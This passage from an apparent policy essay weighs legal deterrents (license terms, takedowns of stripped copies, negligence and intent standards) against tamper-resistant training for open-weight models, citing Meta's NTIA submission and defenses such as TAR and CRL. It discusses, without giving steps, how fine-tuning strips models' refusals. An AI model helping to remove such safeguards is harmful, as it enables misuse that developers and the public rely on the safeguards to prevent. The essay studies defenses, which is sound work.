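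A similar law for safeguards would need an agreed test, such as a set of harmful requests and a minimum refusal rate. It would also need exceptions for security companies and researchers, who have better reasons to remove refusals than most people have to remove markers. No court appears to have tested the license requirement, so it shows how legislators could combine the two deterrents but not whether the combination works.

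### Proof of reasonable care

Tamper-resistant training could also affect what a developer owes to people harmed by a model whose safeguards have been removed. American courts often judge negligence by a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a developer is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

Suppose stripped copies of a model would cause $4 million of harm, and tamper-resistant training would cost $300,000. If free copies are widely available, the training might prevent only 1% of the harm, or $40,000, and a developer could reasonably skip it. If takedowns kept copies scarce, the training might prevent 20%, or $800,000, and skipping it would be careless. Effective action against copies would therefore raise the standard of care for developers, which is another way the two kinds of deterrent can be complements.

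Developers could not defend themselves forever by pointing out that no competitor uses such training. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that lost barges in a storm, Hand held the owners responsible for not having working radios, even though few tugs carried them. But radios already worked well, and a court would be much less likely to require a method like TAR, which resisted attacks better than its rivals but made the model far less useful.

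Rewarding developers for taking precautions also creates a risk of substitution. A company might adopt a cheap but ineffective defense, describe it as reasonable care, and feel safer releasing a more dangerous model. Courts and regulators could reduce that risk by asking for results from outside testers instead of accepting the name of a method as sufficient evidence. They would also have to update the standard of reasonable care as attacks improved.

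### Proof of intent

A safeguard that is hard to break by accident makes it easier to prove that somebody broke it on purpose. Suppose 1,000 companies fine-tune a model. Twenty deliberately remove its refusals, and 200 others weaken them by accident. If an investigator finds a company whose model no longer refuses, the chance that the company acted deliberately is only 9%. If better training cuts the accidents to five, the chance rises to 80%, even if all 20 deliberate attempts still succeed.

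A defense could therefore be useful in court without being strong enough to stop a determined attacker. One defense that *TamperBench* tested, CRL, did almost nothing against deliberate attacks but reduced the effect of harmless fine-tuning. An investigator would need that property, particularly under a ban like Llama 3.2's, which covers only people who remove safety measures "intentionally".

Deliberately removing a model's refusals still does not prove that someone was planning a crime. Penetration testers do it too, so a prosecutor would need other evidence, such as messages about a victim. The argument that removal shows intent also does not apply to most people who use these models, because they downloaded a copy whose safeguards someone else had removed.

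### Do developers offer license terms in place of technical protection?

The case for substitution so far has been about users who respond to whichever deterrent they meet first. Developers might also use legal deterrents in place of technical ones, by pointing to their license terms when regulators ask what they are doing about misuse.

In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president, asked the public about the risks of open weights. In its reply, Meta (2024) cited its license's ban on various harmful uses as part of what it called responsible open source, listed some of those uses, and mentioned that people could report violations. Stability AI, which publishes image generators, also cited its license and use policy in a reply.

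Meta acknowledged that a skilled developer could remove a model's guardrails, and said that determined, well-funded people could overcome any technical method it knew of for regaining control of published weights. For that reason, it said, it concentrated on assessing and reducing risks before release.

NTIA also asked which "security, legal, or other measures" could reliably limit how people use published weights. Meta had presented its license as a sign of responsibility, but in response to this question it only referred the agency to that same answer about technical control, which does not mention the license or use policy.

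The submission is only weak evidence that Meta chose license terms over technical protection. Meta also said more than 350 people had tested Llama 2 for harmful behavior before release, and described Llama Guard, a filter it had published for others to use. Meta did not mention training models to resist tampering, but the first draft of TAR appeared only later that year.

Developers' later choices also do not suggest that they simply replaced license terms with technical protection. If they saw the two as substitutes, those that loosened their licenses should have made their models' safeguards harder to remove. Google and Meta moved to permissive licenses and NVIDIA dropped its guardrail clause, yet no major developer is known to have adopted tamper-resistant training. The more likely explanation for these choices is that customers prefer models with few restrictions and no loss of quality,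 and no regulator requires either deterrent.

Regulators could still encourage substitution. Henderson and Lemley note that NTIA's final report considered letting a government agency review and approve licenses before developers release a model's weights. If an approved license were enough to satisfy the agency, a developer would have less reason to pay for technical protection. Henderson and Lemley advise developers to emphasize technical measures more, and warn policymakers not to rely on private enforcement until a court has tested it. But at present, replacing a license that nobody enforces with training that makes safeguards a few dollars more expensive to remove would achieve little.

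### Limited budgets

Even if two deterrents are complements, they compete for money and staff time. An engineer who spends a month on tamper-resistant training cannot spend that month looking for copies of the model with the safeguards removed. Opponents of doing both might argue that it is better to do one well.

The cost model suggests that legal and technical deterrents strengthen each other, provided that spending on either has some effect. Suppose stripping a model's safeguards initially costs $5, a copy that is already stripped is free, and the user takes the cheaper option. Each $1,000 spent on training raises the cost of stripping by $1, and each $1,000 spent on takedowns raises the cost of a copy by $1. With a budget of $45,000, spending everything on training leaves the user's cost at $0, and spending everything on takedowns raises it to $5. Spending $20,000 on training and $25,000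 on takedowns raises it to $25.

The advice changes if the cost of one option can't be raised. If people can always find a free copy, spending on training won't deter them. If switching to another model and stripping its safeguards costs $20, any spending that raises the other two costs above $20 is wasted.

Different organizations also control the different parts. Developers pay for training and accept any loss in quality, while hubs pay moderators and deal with angry users. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem by imagining an island where each citizen builds a section of the sea wall. The lowest section determines how well the wall protects everyone, so nobody has much reason to build higher than their neighbors. Similarly, a developer that expects hubs to leave stripped copies online has little reason to pay for tamper-resistant training, and a hub that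 expects someone to strip the model again within minutes has little reason to delete the copies.
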